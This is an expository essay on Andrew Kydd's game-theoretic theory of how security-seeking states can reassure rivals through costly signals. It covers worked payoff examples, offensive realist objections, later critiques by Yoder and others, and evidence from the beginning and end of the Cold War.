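# Costly reassurance: Andrew Kydd's theory of how rival states build trust

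## Why states that want only security may still mistrust each other

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so states with no wish to attack may still end up in conflict. Scholars disagree about how often this happens and whether states can escape it. Kydd (2005) offered one of the more hopeful answers in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, which uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. He studies reassurance, in which a state persuades a rival that it wants only security by taking a risk that an aggressive state would refuse.

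Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrated the problem with the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that size could also raid Germany's coast, stop its trade or cut off its colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy, Britain objected that such a force could only be an offensive weapon. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas for the British "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". Jervis thought Grey half right. The German navy was an anti-British instrument, but the British navy could hold German colonies and trade hostage in any quarrel, whether Britain meant it to or not. States rarely have a means of protection as harmless as a householder's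 window bars, which alarm only burglars.

### How Kydd came to the problem

Andrew Kydd is a professor of political science at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. The earliest refereed journal articles on his curriculum vitae (Kydd, 2025) are two from 1997, the year after his doctorate. "Game Theory and the Spiral Model" is about the older idea that fear and rearmament feed on each other. The other article is "Sheep in Sheep's Clothing: Why Security Seekers Do Not Fight Each Other".

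Three years later, Kydd (2000) set out the theory of reassurance in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*. He argued that scholars who blamed mistrust for failures of cooperation often neglected what states could do to dispel it. He proposed that states could use costly signals, actions that reveal what a state wants because a state with other aims would lose too much by taking them. His main result was that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. His 2005 book developed this idea into a set of models and used them to reinterpret the Cold War.

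In a review, Arena called Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* in many ways the first rigorous analysis of trust in the field. Earlier accounts of the security dilemma relied on cognitive error to explain why leaders misread one another and became hostile. In Kydd's theory, leaders can reason perfectly well and still end up in a needless conflict.

### Two preference orders

In the basic model, two states each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Cooperating might mean limiting their forces, and defecting might mean building them up. Game theorists use conventional letters for the four possible payoffs. Each state gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, it gets T and the other gets S, often called the sucker's payoff.

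Kydd distinguishes two types of state by what they really want. A security-seeking state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperative rival, while a greedy state prefers to exploit the rival. Both types rank the other outcomes in the same order, as these illustrative payoffs show.

| Outcome for the state | Security-seeking state | Greedy state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (R) | 1 | 2/3 |
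| It defects, the rival cooperates (T) | 2/3 | 1 |
| Both defect (P) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| It cooperates, the rival defects (S) | 0 | 0 |

The greedy column is the prisoner's dilemma. A greedy state does better by defecting whatever its rival does, so in a single encounter it always defects. The security-seeking column is the trust dilemma, also called the stag hunt after a story by Rousseau. The hunters catch a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, but, as Jervis pointed out, none will stay unless he thinks the others will. Two security-seeking states in this position have no quarrel, and each would defect only for fear that the other will.

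A theory of cooperation can depend on whether states prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperative rival. Slantchev, reviewing *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, observed that analyses of cooperation usually assume prisoner's dilemma preferences, which leaves them to explain why states would ever pass up a short-term gain. Kydd lets preferences vary and assumes that each state knows its own but not its rival's. A security-seeking state therefore does not know whether it is in a stag hunt, where cooperation could suit both sides, or a mixed game against an opponent that will defect regardless.

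Real documents can leave the same thing unclear. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. W. G. Nicholson, who wrote it, argued that Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if it alone built, and would be much worse off if Russia alone built. If both built, they would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The balance therefore favoured building. Jervis noticed that Nicholson never considered the case in which neither side built, an omission that strongly biased the analysis. The omission also leaves Britain's type unclear, because a reader can't tell whether London would have preferred no railways at all to having the only one.

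### Trust as a probability

Kydd defines trust as the probability, written t, that one state assigns to the other being security-seeking. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which suggests goodwill or a bond between people. A state with t = 0.9 is fairly confident that its rival wants only security, while a state with t = 0.1 thinks its rival is almost certainly greedy.

This definition makes it possible to calculate how much trust cooperation needs. Suppose a security-seeking state meets its rival once, and expects a security-seeking rival to cooperate and a greedy one to defect. The average payoffs from its two choices are:

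- cooperate: tR + (1 − t)S
- defect: tT + (1 − t)P

Cooperating is the better choice when the first sum is larger than the second, which rearranges to t(R − T) > (1 − t)(P − S). On the left is what the state gains by joining a cooperative rival instead of exploiting it, weighted by the chance that the rival is of that kind. On the right is what it loses by cooperating with a greedy rival, again weighted by the chance. Solving for t gives the trust threshold, the lowest level of trust at which a security-seeking state will risk cooperating:

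(P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

With the payoffs in the table, P − S and R − T are both 1/3, so the threshold is 1/2. A state with t = 0.4 expects 0.4 from cooperating and about 0.47 from defecting, so it defects. A state with t = 0.6 expects 0.6 from cooperating and about 0.53 from defecting, so it cooperates. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020), a laboratory test of Kydd's theory, used payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for the same four outcomes. Its threshold is also 1/2, because the threshold depends only on the gaps between the payoffs.

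For a greedy state, R − T is negative, and no level of trust would make it cooperate in a single encounter. Confidence that the rival will cooperate only makes defecting more attractive.

Now take two security-seeking states that each put t at 0.4. Both defect, and each gets 1/3 when it could have had 1. Neither has misjudged the odds, because if four in ten states are security-seeking, 0.4 is the right estimate for a stranger, even though this stranger is in fact security-seeking. This is the tragic version of the security dilemma. If types are independent, it is also the less common version, because at those odds only 16 pairs in 100 consist of two security-seeking states. In the other 84, at least one side is greedy and the suspicion is deserved. Arena credits Kydd with showing something similar, that most spirals of hostility are probably not tragic.

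The derivation assumes that a security-seeking rival will cooperate. Two such states could trust each other a great deal, in Kydd's sense, and still defect because each expects the other to. Yoder and Haynes follow Kydd in setting this possibility aside, arguing that sufficiently trusting players would be unlikely to settle on the worse outcome when a better one was open to both. The assumption is reasonable, but it excludes one way cooperation can fail in a stag hunt.

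The threshold depends strongly on how badly a state would suffer if it cooperated alone. If S falls from 0 to −1 and nothing else changes, the threshold rises from 1/2 to 4/5, and at S = −3 it is about 0.91. Jervis had made the same point without algebra. A hunter who will starve if he misses a meal may chase the rabbit even though he likes venison and trusts his companions a great deal. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could watch disturbances on the Continent calmly because it would still have time to stop an aggressor once the aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not wait that long, and it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs.

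### The case for assuming the worst

Offensive realism is the view that states can never be sure of each other's intentions and must therefore assume the worst. In the interview *Conversations in International Relations*, its leading advocate, John Mearsheimer (2006), derived the view from five assumptions: no authority stands above states, all great powers have some capacity to attack, states can never be certain of each other's intentions, they want to survive, and they act rationally. He does not assume that states are aggressive. He argued that even if every great power were content with things as they are, they would still have to compete, because a state that misjudges its neighbour has no equivalent of the police to call for help.

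In the second part of *Conversations in International Relations*, Mearsheimer added that the argument depends on at least some chance that a greedy state exists, since states that knew they all wanted only to survive would have nothing to fear. Kydd starts from the same uncertainty but disagrees with Mearsheimer over what states can do about it.

Offensive realists have good reasons for thinking that the answer is very little. Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, set several of them out in International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). Plans for using force belong to a handful of people who want to keep them secret and can lie about them, even in a democracy. Outsiders who try to infer those plans from a country's character do not get far. Historians with the archives open and the benefit of hindsight still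 argue over whether Imperial Germany wanted security or domination, and a government in 1910 had much less to go on. Nor would knowing the goal settle the matter, in Rosato's view, because a state that wants only to be safe may decide that the surest way is to eliminate its rivals. (In Kydd's terms such a state counts as greedy, since it would rather exploit a cooperative rival than cooperate with it, whatever its motive.)

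Intentions also change. Jervis had already warned that decision makers cannot bind their successors, and Mearsheimer gives this more weight than almost anything else. Leaders who are content today may change their minds or be replaced within ten years. Suppose a state is 90 per cent sure that its rival is security-seeking now, and thinks that such a rival has a 75 per cent chance of remaining so for a decade. Its trust over the decade is then about 68 per cent, so it should defect if it needs 80 per cent to cooperate.

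The threshold also rises with the harm a mistake would do. If cooperating with the wrong rival could mean conquest, S is enormously negative and the threshold moves close to 1. It may then be prudent for a state to arm even if it thinks its rival is probably peaceful, and is probably right.

A high threshold does not by itself rule out cooperation, however. If a rival could do something that raised trust from 0.5 to 0.99, even a very exposed state could risk cooperating. Offensive realists therefore also need to show that nothing a state can do will raise trust that much. They argue that signals are either too weak to convince or too dangerous to send, which Yoder and Haynes call the "Goldilocks problem". Greedy states will also declare peaceful intentions, because doing so is easy and safe, and Rosato points out that aggressors have every reason to look harmless until they are ready. A deep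 cut in arms would be more convincing, but it would leave the sender exposed if the rival turned out to be greedy, and for that reason, he argues, great powers have rarely made one.

Mearsheimer grants that states could in theory solve this problem by building only defensive weapons, but objects that in practice hardly anyone can tell them from offensive ones. Rosato notes that states tried to do so at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 and failed. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, found that reassurance can be difficult even when the distinction is clear. When defence has the advantage, even greedy states have reason to choose defensive forces, so that choice reveals little about a state's motives, and the state must make large concessions to prove more. Montgomery did find that a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself if offence and defence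 are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. But those conditions are narrow, and a government cannot create them at will.

Mearsheimer told his interviewers that anyone who showed that states can communicate their intentions would deal his theory "a mortal blow". He also said that states should keep gathering power even if signals worked, because intentions might change later. These remarks are consistent only if a successful signal must show a state's future intentions as well as its present ones. Kydd requires only an act that a greedy state would refuse and a security-seeking one would accept. He looks for it in a game of two rounds, where states can begin by putting less than their survival at stake. The two camps disagree about whether any signal can be costly enough to convince a wary rival and still safe enough for a wary state to send.

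## Kydd's argument and the objections to its assumptions

Kydd replies to the offensive realists by letting the two states interact twice. In the first round, both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each then sees what the other did, revises its trust and chooses again. The second round has the payoffs in the earlier table, and the first has the same payoffs multiplied by α, the first-round stakes. At α = 0.5 the first round matters half as much as the second, and at α = 2 twice as much. Kydd suggested that the first round might be a trade treaty and the second a security treaty.

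### Why a greedy state pays more for the same gesture

If a state cooperates in the first round and its rival defects, it earns nothing, whereas defecting would have earned it α/3. Both types lose the same amount in this case, because a greedy state values its own safety as much as a security-seeking one does. Their payoffs differ only when the rival cooperates. A security-seeking state then gets α by cooperating and 2α/3 by defecting, so cooperating leaves it α/3 better off. A greedy state gets 2α/3 by cooperating and α by defecting, so cooperating leaves it α/3 worse off.

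In return, a state hopes to gain the rival's trust in the second round, which both types value equally. A security-seeking rival will cooperate once convinced. A security-seeking state then gets 1 by cooperating too, while a greedy state gets 1 by exploiting the rival. Either type would get 1/3 if the rival stayed suspicious. The gain from being trusted is therefore 2/3, and a state with trust t expects to receive it with probability t.

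These sums set two limits on α. A greedy state loses α/3 by cooperating first, whatever its rival does, and expects to gain 2t/3, so it will not imitate a security-seeking state if α ≥ 2t. A security-seeking state loses α/3 with probability 1 − t but gains α/3 with probability t, so its average loss from cooperating first is only α(1 − 2t)/3. It will take the risk if α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t). Once t reaches 1/2, the upper limit disappears, because a security-seeking state would cooperate even in a single encounter. Between the limits there is a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which the two types act differently. Security-seeking states open by cooperating and greedy ones by defecting, so the first move reveals the type. Kydd's 2000 result rested on this difference in willingness to take risks.

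"Costly" is a slightly misleading word for such a signal, because a security-seeking state that cooperates accepts a risk rather than a certain loss. If its rival reciprocates, the state gains.

### A worked example

Suppose each state thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the other is security-seeking. That is below the trust threshold of 1/2, so both would defect in a single encounter. With two rounds, signals separate the types for any α between 2/3 and 2.

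At α = 1, a security-seeking state that cooperates first can expect 0.33 from the first round. In the second, it gets 1 if its rival has also proved security-seeking and 1/3 if not, for an expected payoff of 0.56 and a total of 0.89. If it defects first, it can expect 0.44 from the first round and 0.33 from the second, because its rival now believes it is greedy, and its total is 0.78. A greedy state can expect a total of 0.78 if it cooperates first and 0.89 if it defects. The table gives the corresponding totals for lower and higher stakes, assuming that the rival takes a cooperative opening as proof of good intentions.

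| First-round stakes (α) | Security-seeking state cooperates first | Security-seeking state defects first | Greedy state cooperates first | Greedy state defects first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 1.67 | 1.22 | 2.00 |

At α = 0.3 the first round is too small to deter imitation. A greedy state does better by cooperating first and waiting for the larger second round, so a cooperative opening no longer proves that a state seeks security. If half of all greedy states imitated, the opening would raise trust only from 1/3 to 1/2. At α = 3 a cooperative opening would be entirely convincing, but a security-seeking state will not make one, because it expects 1.56 from cooperating and 1.67 from defecting. Two such states end up with 1.33 each when they could have had 4.

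Outside the separating range, the game has other equilibria. With low trust and low stakes, greedy states sometimes imitate security-seeking ones, and security-seeking states only sometimes cooperate in the second round. With low trust and high stakes, both types defect throughout, as offensive realists expect. With high trust and low stakes, both types cooperate at first, but only security-seeking states continue. Both types could also defect in both rounds at any level of trust, though Yoder and Haynes point out that cooperation in the first round helps trusting states coordinate in the second.

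### How precise the signal has to be

If trust falls to 0.1, the workable stakes run from 0.20 to 0.25. Some range always remains, because a greedy state loses α/3 by making the gesture while a security-seeking state loses α(1 − 2t)/3, which is smaller whenever t is above zero. Kydd concluded that security-seeking states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The more they mistrust each other, the smaller the first step must be.

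But the range of workable stakes shrinks much faster than trust does. Its width is 4t²/(1 − 2t), which is 1.33 when trust is 1/3 and 0.05 when trust is 0.1. The two types differ only in how they fare against a cooperative rival, and a very mistrustful state thinks it is unlikely to meet one. Even inside the range, the incentives are weak. At α = 0.22, a security-seeking state expects 0.422 from cooperating first and 0.414 from defecting, so small errors about the payoffs or about trust could reverse the choice. If t is 0.13 rather than 0.10, for example, the workable stakes run from 0.26 to 0.35, which does not overlap with the range for 0.10.

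Kydd also argued that if reassurance fails, the natural interpretation is that at least one side was greedy. That seems too strong, because two security-seeking governments could fail simply by choosing a gesture slightly too large or too small. When trust is low, it would be surprising if they chose the right size.

Kydd also assumes that both states know the payoffs, even if they doubt each other's aims. Governments usually know less than this. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, make the payoffs uncertain instead. In their model, neither state can be sure whether military technology favours the attacker, which would turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Each state receives a slightly inaccurate estimate of how much attacking pays off. A state must defect if its estimate clearly favours attack. A state with a somewhat lower estimate knows that its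 rival's may be higher, so it defects too, and the same reasoning extends to states whose estimates strongly favour cooperation. Provided that defecting is not too risky, neither state cooperates, even when each is certain that the other would return its cooperation. In many of these situations, letting the states talk beforehand makes no difference. Yoder and Haynes think Kydd's logic still holds, because Acharya and Ramsay did not allow costly signals.

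### When one state is rising

Brandon Yoder, who carried out the laboratory test with Kyle Haynes, has since questioned several of the theory's assumptions. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) argues that models such as Kydd's make reassurance look easier than it is, though he does not deny that it can work. He also argues that states find it harder to prove that they are harmless than to prove that they will fight.

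Kydd's game leaves out the shifts in power that occur when one country grows faster than another. A rising state may behave well only because it is still weak. If it is greedy, it has strong reasons to cooperate, since an open challenge would provoke opposition before it was ready. In the worked example, increasing the value of the second round has roughly the same effect as lowering α, and a greedy state begins to benefit from imitation.

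Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s. China had so far done little to overturn the existing order, but some American observers noted that even a greedy China would have behaved well, because cooperation allowed it to avoid containment and keep its economy growing. The United States remained uncertain and hedged, competing with China without going to war. States that want to look tough do not have this difficulty, because a state willing to fight while weak will be more willing once it is strong.

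The main replies concern how the declining state can get better evidence. Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, modelled a policy of limited containment. A greedy rising state that will face some opposition anyway has less to gain by pretending, so the declining state can learn more from a rising state's cooperation. If hedging halves the prize for being believed in the example with trust at 1/3, the workable stakes run from 1/3 to 1 instead of from 2/3 to 2, and smaller gestures become convincing. In Yoder's model, the signals are informative enough to dissuade the declining state from preventive war even when power shifts a great deal. The policy also causes some needless competition, because it contains security-seeking states too.

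A declining state could also test a rising state's intentions by withdrawing from a region. Yoder (2019), in *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism*, argued that withdrawal gives a greedy rising state a chance to overturn the regional order at once. If the rising state holds back when nothing is stopping it, its restraint is stronger evidence that it isn't greedy. This evidence is most valuable when the declining state withdraws early and from a position of strength, which is also when a government will find withdrawal hardest to justify at home.

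Yoder's doctoral dissertation, *The Uncertainty of Decline*, looked for both policies in historical cases, including Britain's withdrawal from the Western Hemisphere around 1900 and its opposition to a rising Germany in the 1890s. The cases largely fitted his models, but he found that leaders had been mostly unaware of what they could learn from such policies. The cases are therefore weak evidence that a government could use either policy deliberately.

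More recent work reaches similar conclusions. *Putting Yourself Out There*, by Schram and Yoder, models a rising state that chooses how far to challenge its rival, and a rival that can respond with anything from inaction to full-scale war. When limited responses are available, the rising state can show its preferences by limiting its challenge, and war does not occur. Strict tit for tat is less informative because, as *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024) explains, it gives greedy states a strong incentive to cooperate. This improves their behaviour for the time being but makes it poor evidence of what they want.

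### Which issue a gesture is about

Kydd's trade treaty can reassure a rival about security only if states that are trustworthy on trade tend to be trustworthy on security. Yoder objects that a state may be easy to live with on one issue and dangerous on another, and that its rival often cannot tell which issue motivates an act. China might be making its claims in the South China Sea because it wants natural resources, regional military power or control of shipping, or because the islands matter to its national identity. The United States cares little about the resources or the symbolism but a great deal about the shipping routes and the military balance, so China's claims could matter to it very little or very much, depending on the motive.

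A greedy state will give the less alarming explanation, as Nazi Germany did in the 1930s when it presented its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans. States making threats have more reason to be frank, since they want concessions on the issues they care about most. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable.

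The confusion can also make a state look more hostile than it is. In the late nineteenth century the United States and Britain had several disputes in the Western Hemisphere, most of them far more important to Washington than to London. As American power grew, the United States got its way, and the two countries largely agreed on the issues that remained. A British official who had taken the disputes as proof of general hostility would have been mistaken.

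Haynes and Yoder's *Offsetting Uncertainty* offers a partial answer. When a state doesn't know what its rival would regard as cooperative, it has more incentive to act on its real preferences, because it can't be sure what to fake. This helps less when the rival's priorities are public, as America's interest in freedom of navigation is. Governments can also choose a first round that resembles the second. For example, a limit on warships would reveal more about a state's naval ambitions than a trade treaty would.

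### What reassurance costs an honest state

In Kydd's game, the only risk a security-seeking state takes by cooperating is that its rival will exploit it. Most real gestures have other drawbacks, and Yoder stresses that security-seeking states suffer them too. A state that cuts its forces, or passes up an easy chance to expand, also becomes weaker against every other country. Arms control and economic ties are convincing only if they favour the rival, because a greedy state would also accept terms that favoured itself.

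Supporting international institutions is expensive too, and even a state that approves of them may prefer to let a stronger one pay. Britain therefore had trouble interpreting the protectionism of the rising United States. American tariffs could have reflected real hostility to open trade, or a wish to enjoy Britain's open market for as long as Britain provided it.

Leaders can back a threat with less sacrifice by promising in public to stand firm, because those who mean it will never face the political penalty for backing down. Promises of restraint are harder to back this way, because publics are more likely to punish concessions than toughness. Yoder cites experiments in which audiences punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for breaking threats, or did not punish them at all.

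Extra losses of this kind can invalidate Kydd's claim that some signal will always work. Suppose that cooperating in the first round also exposes the sender to a third country, which lowers its payoff by 0.1 whatever its rival does. With trust at 1/3, the workable stakes now run from 0.37 to 1.1. With trust at 0.1, no stakes work, because the expected reward for being believed is only about 0.07 and no security-seeking state would accept a loss of 0.1 to get it. A narrow range of stakes would still work if the exposure shrank in proportion to the gesture, but a government cannot count on the exposure shrinking in this way.

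A state may be able to avoid much of this risk by signaling through domestic policy. According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, Roseanne McManus and her co-authors argue in the American Political Science Review that domestic policies are often more useful than arms reductions for building trust between rivals, because they can reveal a state's intentions abroad without exposing it to exploitation. In the worked example, suppose trust is 0.1 and a reform raises a security-seeking state's payoff by α/3 and lowers a greedy state's by the same amount, whatever the rival does. A greedy state will still refuse to imitate once α reaches 0.20. But the security-seeking state no longer has anything to fear from its rival, so the upper limit of 0.25 disappears and a bold reform works as well as a cautious one.

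Different observers find different reforms reassuring. After Park Chung-hee's coup in South Korea in May 1961, American officials could not rule out that Park, who had past communist ties, was a communist agent. His regime cracked down on communists and pushed through economic reforms by authoritarian means. By October the American ambassador was writing that the regime offered "much hope", and President Kennedy received Park at the White House late that year.

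The argument depends on a link between what a government wants at home and what it wants abroad, and that link is often weak. A government might open its markets because it is tired of rivalry, or because it needs the growth to pay for a larger army, and the reform looks the same in either case. Domestic decisions are therefore unlikely to prove a state's type, but they may not need to. If they raise trust from 0.1 to 0.3, the range of workable stakes for the next international gesture widens from 0.20–0.25 to 0.60–1.50, which gives a government a much better chance of choosing stakes that work.

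## Evidence from the Cold War and from laboratory experiments

Governments cannot calculate how large a first gesture should be, so it matters whether any of them has found the right size in practice. Kydd looked for evidence in the Cold War, using his models to explain how the rivalry began after 1945 and ended in the late 1980s. Yoder and Haynes later tested one of those models in a laboratory experiment in which students played for money.

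### How the Cold War began

Revisionist historians see the Cold War as a tragic spiral between two security-seeking states. Traditionalists see a non-tragic spiral, in which at least one side was greedy and the other had good reason to be afraid. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd sides with the traditionalists. He argues that the United States wanted security and was fairly trusting at first, while the Soviet Union was suspicious and may well have wanted to expand.

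Kydd argues that most spirals are not tragic, even when states can learn about each other. Suppose six in ten states are security-seeking, and each state receives a report on its rival that is right 80 per cent of the time. With the payoffs used so far, a security-seeking state will cooperate after a good report and defect after a bad one. Two such states fall into conflict 36 per cent of the time, because at least one of them has received a misleading report, while a pair with a greedy member always falls into conflict. About one in six of the pairs in conflict is therefore tragic, and this would fall to about one in ten if reports were right 90 per cent of the time.

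Odds like these can't settle an individual case, so Kydd also examines the early Cold War disputes, including those over Poland, Bulgaria, Romania and Iran. Some of this evidence is ambiguous. Even a Soviet government that wasn't greedy would have wanted an obedient Poland if it feared another German invasion. Soviet conduct in Iran is somewhat harder to explain by fear, because Stalin kept troops in the north of the country past the agreed March 1946 deadline while pressing for an oil concession.

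Arena admired the models but thought they fitted this history badly. In Kydd's model a stronger state is more likely to be expansionist, and in 1945 the United States was much stronger than the Soviet Union. The model also implies that states should judge an open rival more accurately than a secretive one, yet Kydd cites evidence that Moscow did not believe the United States was security-seeking. Poland and Iran were weak neighbours, so Soviet conduct towards them is only indirect evidence of how Moscow would have treated a country with atomic bombs. Kydd may still be right about Stalin, but most of the support for that argument has to come from the historical record rather than the models.

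### Gorbachev's concessions

The end of the Cold War fits the theory better. Kydd had already used Mikhail Gorbachev's policies as his main illustration in 2000. Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and soon began talking about disarmament and common security. A greedy leader could have said the same things just as easily, so the theory has to explain why American officials came to believe him.

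The first large concession was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed in Washington on 8 December 1987. It abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges of roughly 300 to 3,400 miles. According to documents from the National Security Archive (2019), the Soviet Union made most of the late adjustments. In February 1987 it stopped insisting that any deal also cover strategic weapons and missile defence, and it later agreed to scrap its newly deployed SS-23 missiles. The Soviet Union also gave up more weapons. The two countries had destroyed more than 2,600 missiles by June 1991, and the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media puts the Soviet number at more than twice the American. *The INF Treaty* puts the ratio of Soviet to American warheads at nearly four to one.

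A greedy Soviet leader might also have signed the 1987 INF Treaty. The Soviet Union gave up more missiles partly because it had more to give up, and it kept its long-range missiles and its larger tank armies in Europe. In return, it got rid of American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. The inspections were probably more revealing than the cuts, since Moscow had resisted letting foreigners into its military sites for decades. Reagan was delighted, and in Red Square in May 1988 he said that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another time, but many other American officials were not yet convinced.

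Gorbachev next agreed, in April 1988, to withdraw from Afghanistan, and the last Soviet troops left on 15 February 1989. Americans had read the invasion of 1979 as proof of Soviet ambition, so the withdrawal was some evidence that this ambition had faded. But the war was expensive and going badly, and greedy states abandon failing wars too. The withdrawal showed that Gorbachev could recognise a failing war, but it was weaker evidence of what he would do if expansion seemed likely to succeed.

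Gorbachev's speech to the United Nations on 7 December 1988 is harder to explain away. He announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men, about a tenth of the total, within two years, without asking for anything in exchange. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with assault-landing and river-crossing units. These forces would have been essential to a surprise attack on Western Europe but were much less useful for defence. A greedy leader would therefore have lost more by the cut than a security-seeking one, as Kydd's argument requires. A patient greedy leader could still have made the cut, because the Warsaw Pact would keep a large army and the decision was reversible.

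The new administration of George H. W. Bush took roughly that view. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, said on television that the Cold War was not over, and Bush ordered a policy review that lasted months. In a speech in May, Bush offered to move "beyond containment" but asked for deeds first, including smaller Soviet forces and self-determination for Eastern Europe.

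Solidarity won nearly every seat it was allowed to contest in Poland's June 1989 election and was leading the government by the end of the summer. Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans in September, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. Soviet troops had crushed reform in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968, but in 1989 the more than 300,000 stationed in East Germany stayed in their barracks. A greedy leader would probably not have held them back, because he would have been giving up the main Soviet gains of the Second World War and could not have recovered them later without a war. Bush and Gorbachev met at Malta in December and talked about cooperating.

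The steps grew larger as trust grew, as they should under Kydd's theory. But in his game both states move at once and both run a risk, whereas Gorbachev moved first and often alone while the United States mostly watched.

Gorbachev could do so partly because nuclear weapons would have deterred an invasion of the Soviet Union however many tank divisions it gave up. In the earlier table, if the payoff from cooperating alone were 0.30 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from 1/2 to about 0.09. A leader with that kind of protection can take large steps on very little trust. Gorbachev's example may be less useful to states without it.

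### Other explanations of the same events

Slantchev warned in his review that such histories cannot test Kydd's theory. Almost any pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium of the model for some set of beliefs and preferences, so finding a pattern that fits only weakly supports the theory. He thought Kydd used the models properly, as a guide to what evidence to look for, but other explanations may fit the evidence equally well.

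One explanation for the end of the Cold War is that the Soviet Union could no longer pay for the rivalry. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argued that earlier studies had badly underestimated Soviet decline. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960 and dropped by half between 1975 and 1980. Over the decade before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet economy, according to CIA estimates that probably overstated Soviet growth. Britain had fallen behind Germany by only 0.8 points a year between 1893 and 1913, which was enough to alarm British politicians and help change the country's foreign policy.

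The Soviet position was also worse than Britain's had been. Even at its peak in 1970, the Soviet economy was only 57 per cent the size of the American one. Britain could hope that the powers overtaking it would quarrel among themselves, but Moscow faced a single rival backed by most of the world's other rich countries. Brooks and Wohlforth looked especially closely at hard-line Soviet officials, who felt the economic pressure but resisted Gorbachev's ideas. If even they could see no alternative to retreat, the ideas cannot have mattered as much as many scholars supposed.

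This explanation weakens Kydd's argument, which depends on greedy leaders behaving differently from security-seeking ones. The argument does not depend on why Gorbachev wanted security, because the model takes preferences as given, as Slantchev noted. Suppose an American official puts trust at 0.2 and is sure that a security-seeking leader would make a particular concession. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that a greedy leader would make it too, seeing the concession raises the official's trust to 0.71. If economic trouble raises that chance to 50 per cent, trust rises only to 0.33.

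Soviet decline does not weaken every concession equally as evidence of reassurance. It explains the retreat from Afghanistan very well and the troop cuts fairly well. It is less convincing for 1989, because a bankrupt state can still use force. Soviet leaders could have saved money by cutting subsidies and garrisons while threatening to return if communist governments fell. Brooks and Wohlforth aim to explain why Moscow chose retrenchment over the status quo, which is a broader question than why it gave up all of Eastern Europe without fighting. Scholars who stress ideas similarly reply that declining powers have responded in many ways, and that few have retreated so peacefully.

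Other scholars credit the leaders themselves. Greiner argues in *The INF Treaty in Perspective* that the missiles would never have left Europe if Reagan and Gorbachev had not come to trust each other. In *Trust or verification?*, Wheeler, Baker and Considine treat Gorbachev's acceptance of inspections as itself an act of trust, since it meant accepting vulnerability. They argue that he had come to think better of American intentions because of his advisers' influence and because he understood that each side's fear fed the other's.

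That fills a gap in Kydd's account, because Washington had made few costly gestures of its own by 1987, and costly signals therefore cannot easily explain why Gorbachev trusted it. They better explain why Americans came to trust Gorbachev. If friendship between leaders had persuaded Washington, its trust should have survived the change of president, since Bush had been vice-president throughout and had met Gorbachev himself. Instead, the Bush administration began with fresh doubts and gave them up only as events in Eastern Europe unfolded. Personal contact seems to have convinced the people who had it, but many others seem to have changed their minds because of concessions.

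Haas (2007), in *The United States and the End of the Cold War*, tried to separate the explanations by comparing when leading figures in the Reagan and Bush administrations changed their assessment of the Soviet threat with when Soviet power, foreign policy and domestic politics changed. Domestic politics matched best. American leaders decided that the Cold War was ending once they thought that Gorbachev was committed to liberal principles and that new institutions would probably protect those principles. This fits poorly with Kydd's emphasis on international concessions, but it supports the argument that domestic reform can reassure a rival. It also bears on the offensive realists' worry that intentions change, because institutions might outlast the leader who creates them. The evidence is thin, however, because the events were so close together that it is difficult to say which of them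 changed anyone's mind. Soviet voters chose among competing candidates for a national legislature in March 1989, just months before Eastern Europe broke away.

### Reassuring one state and alarming another

*Trust Building, Trust Breaking* (Kydd 2001) examines NATO's post-Cold War admission of Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999 as a policy that both built and destroyed trust. Candidates had to meet conditions that included democratic government, civilian control of the army and settling disputes with their neighbours. A government that meant to bully its neighbours would have found these conditions costly, so meeting them was a credible signal of peaceful intentions. The prospect of membership also gave countries a reason to behave well.

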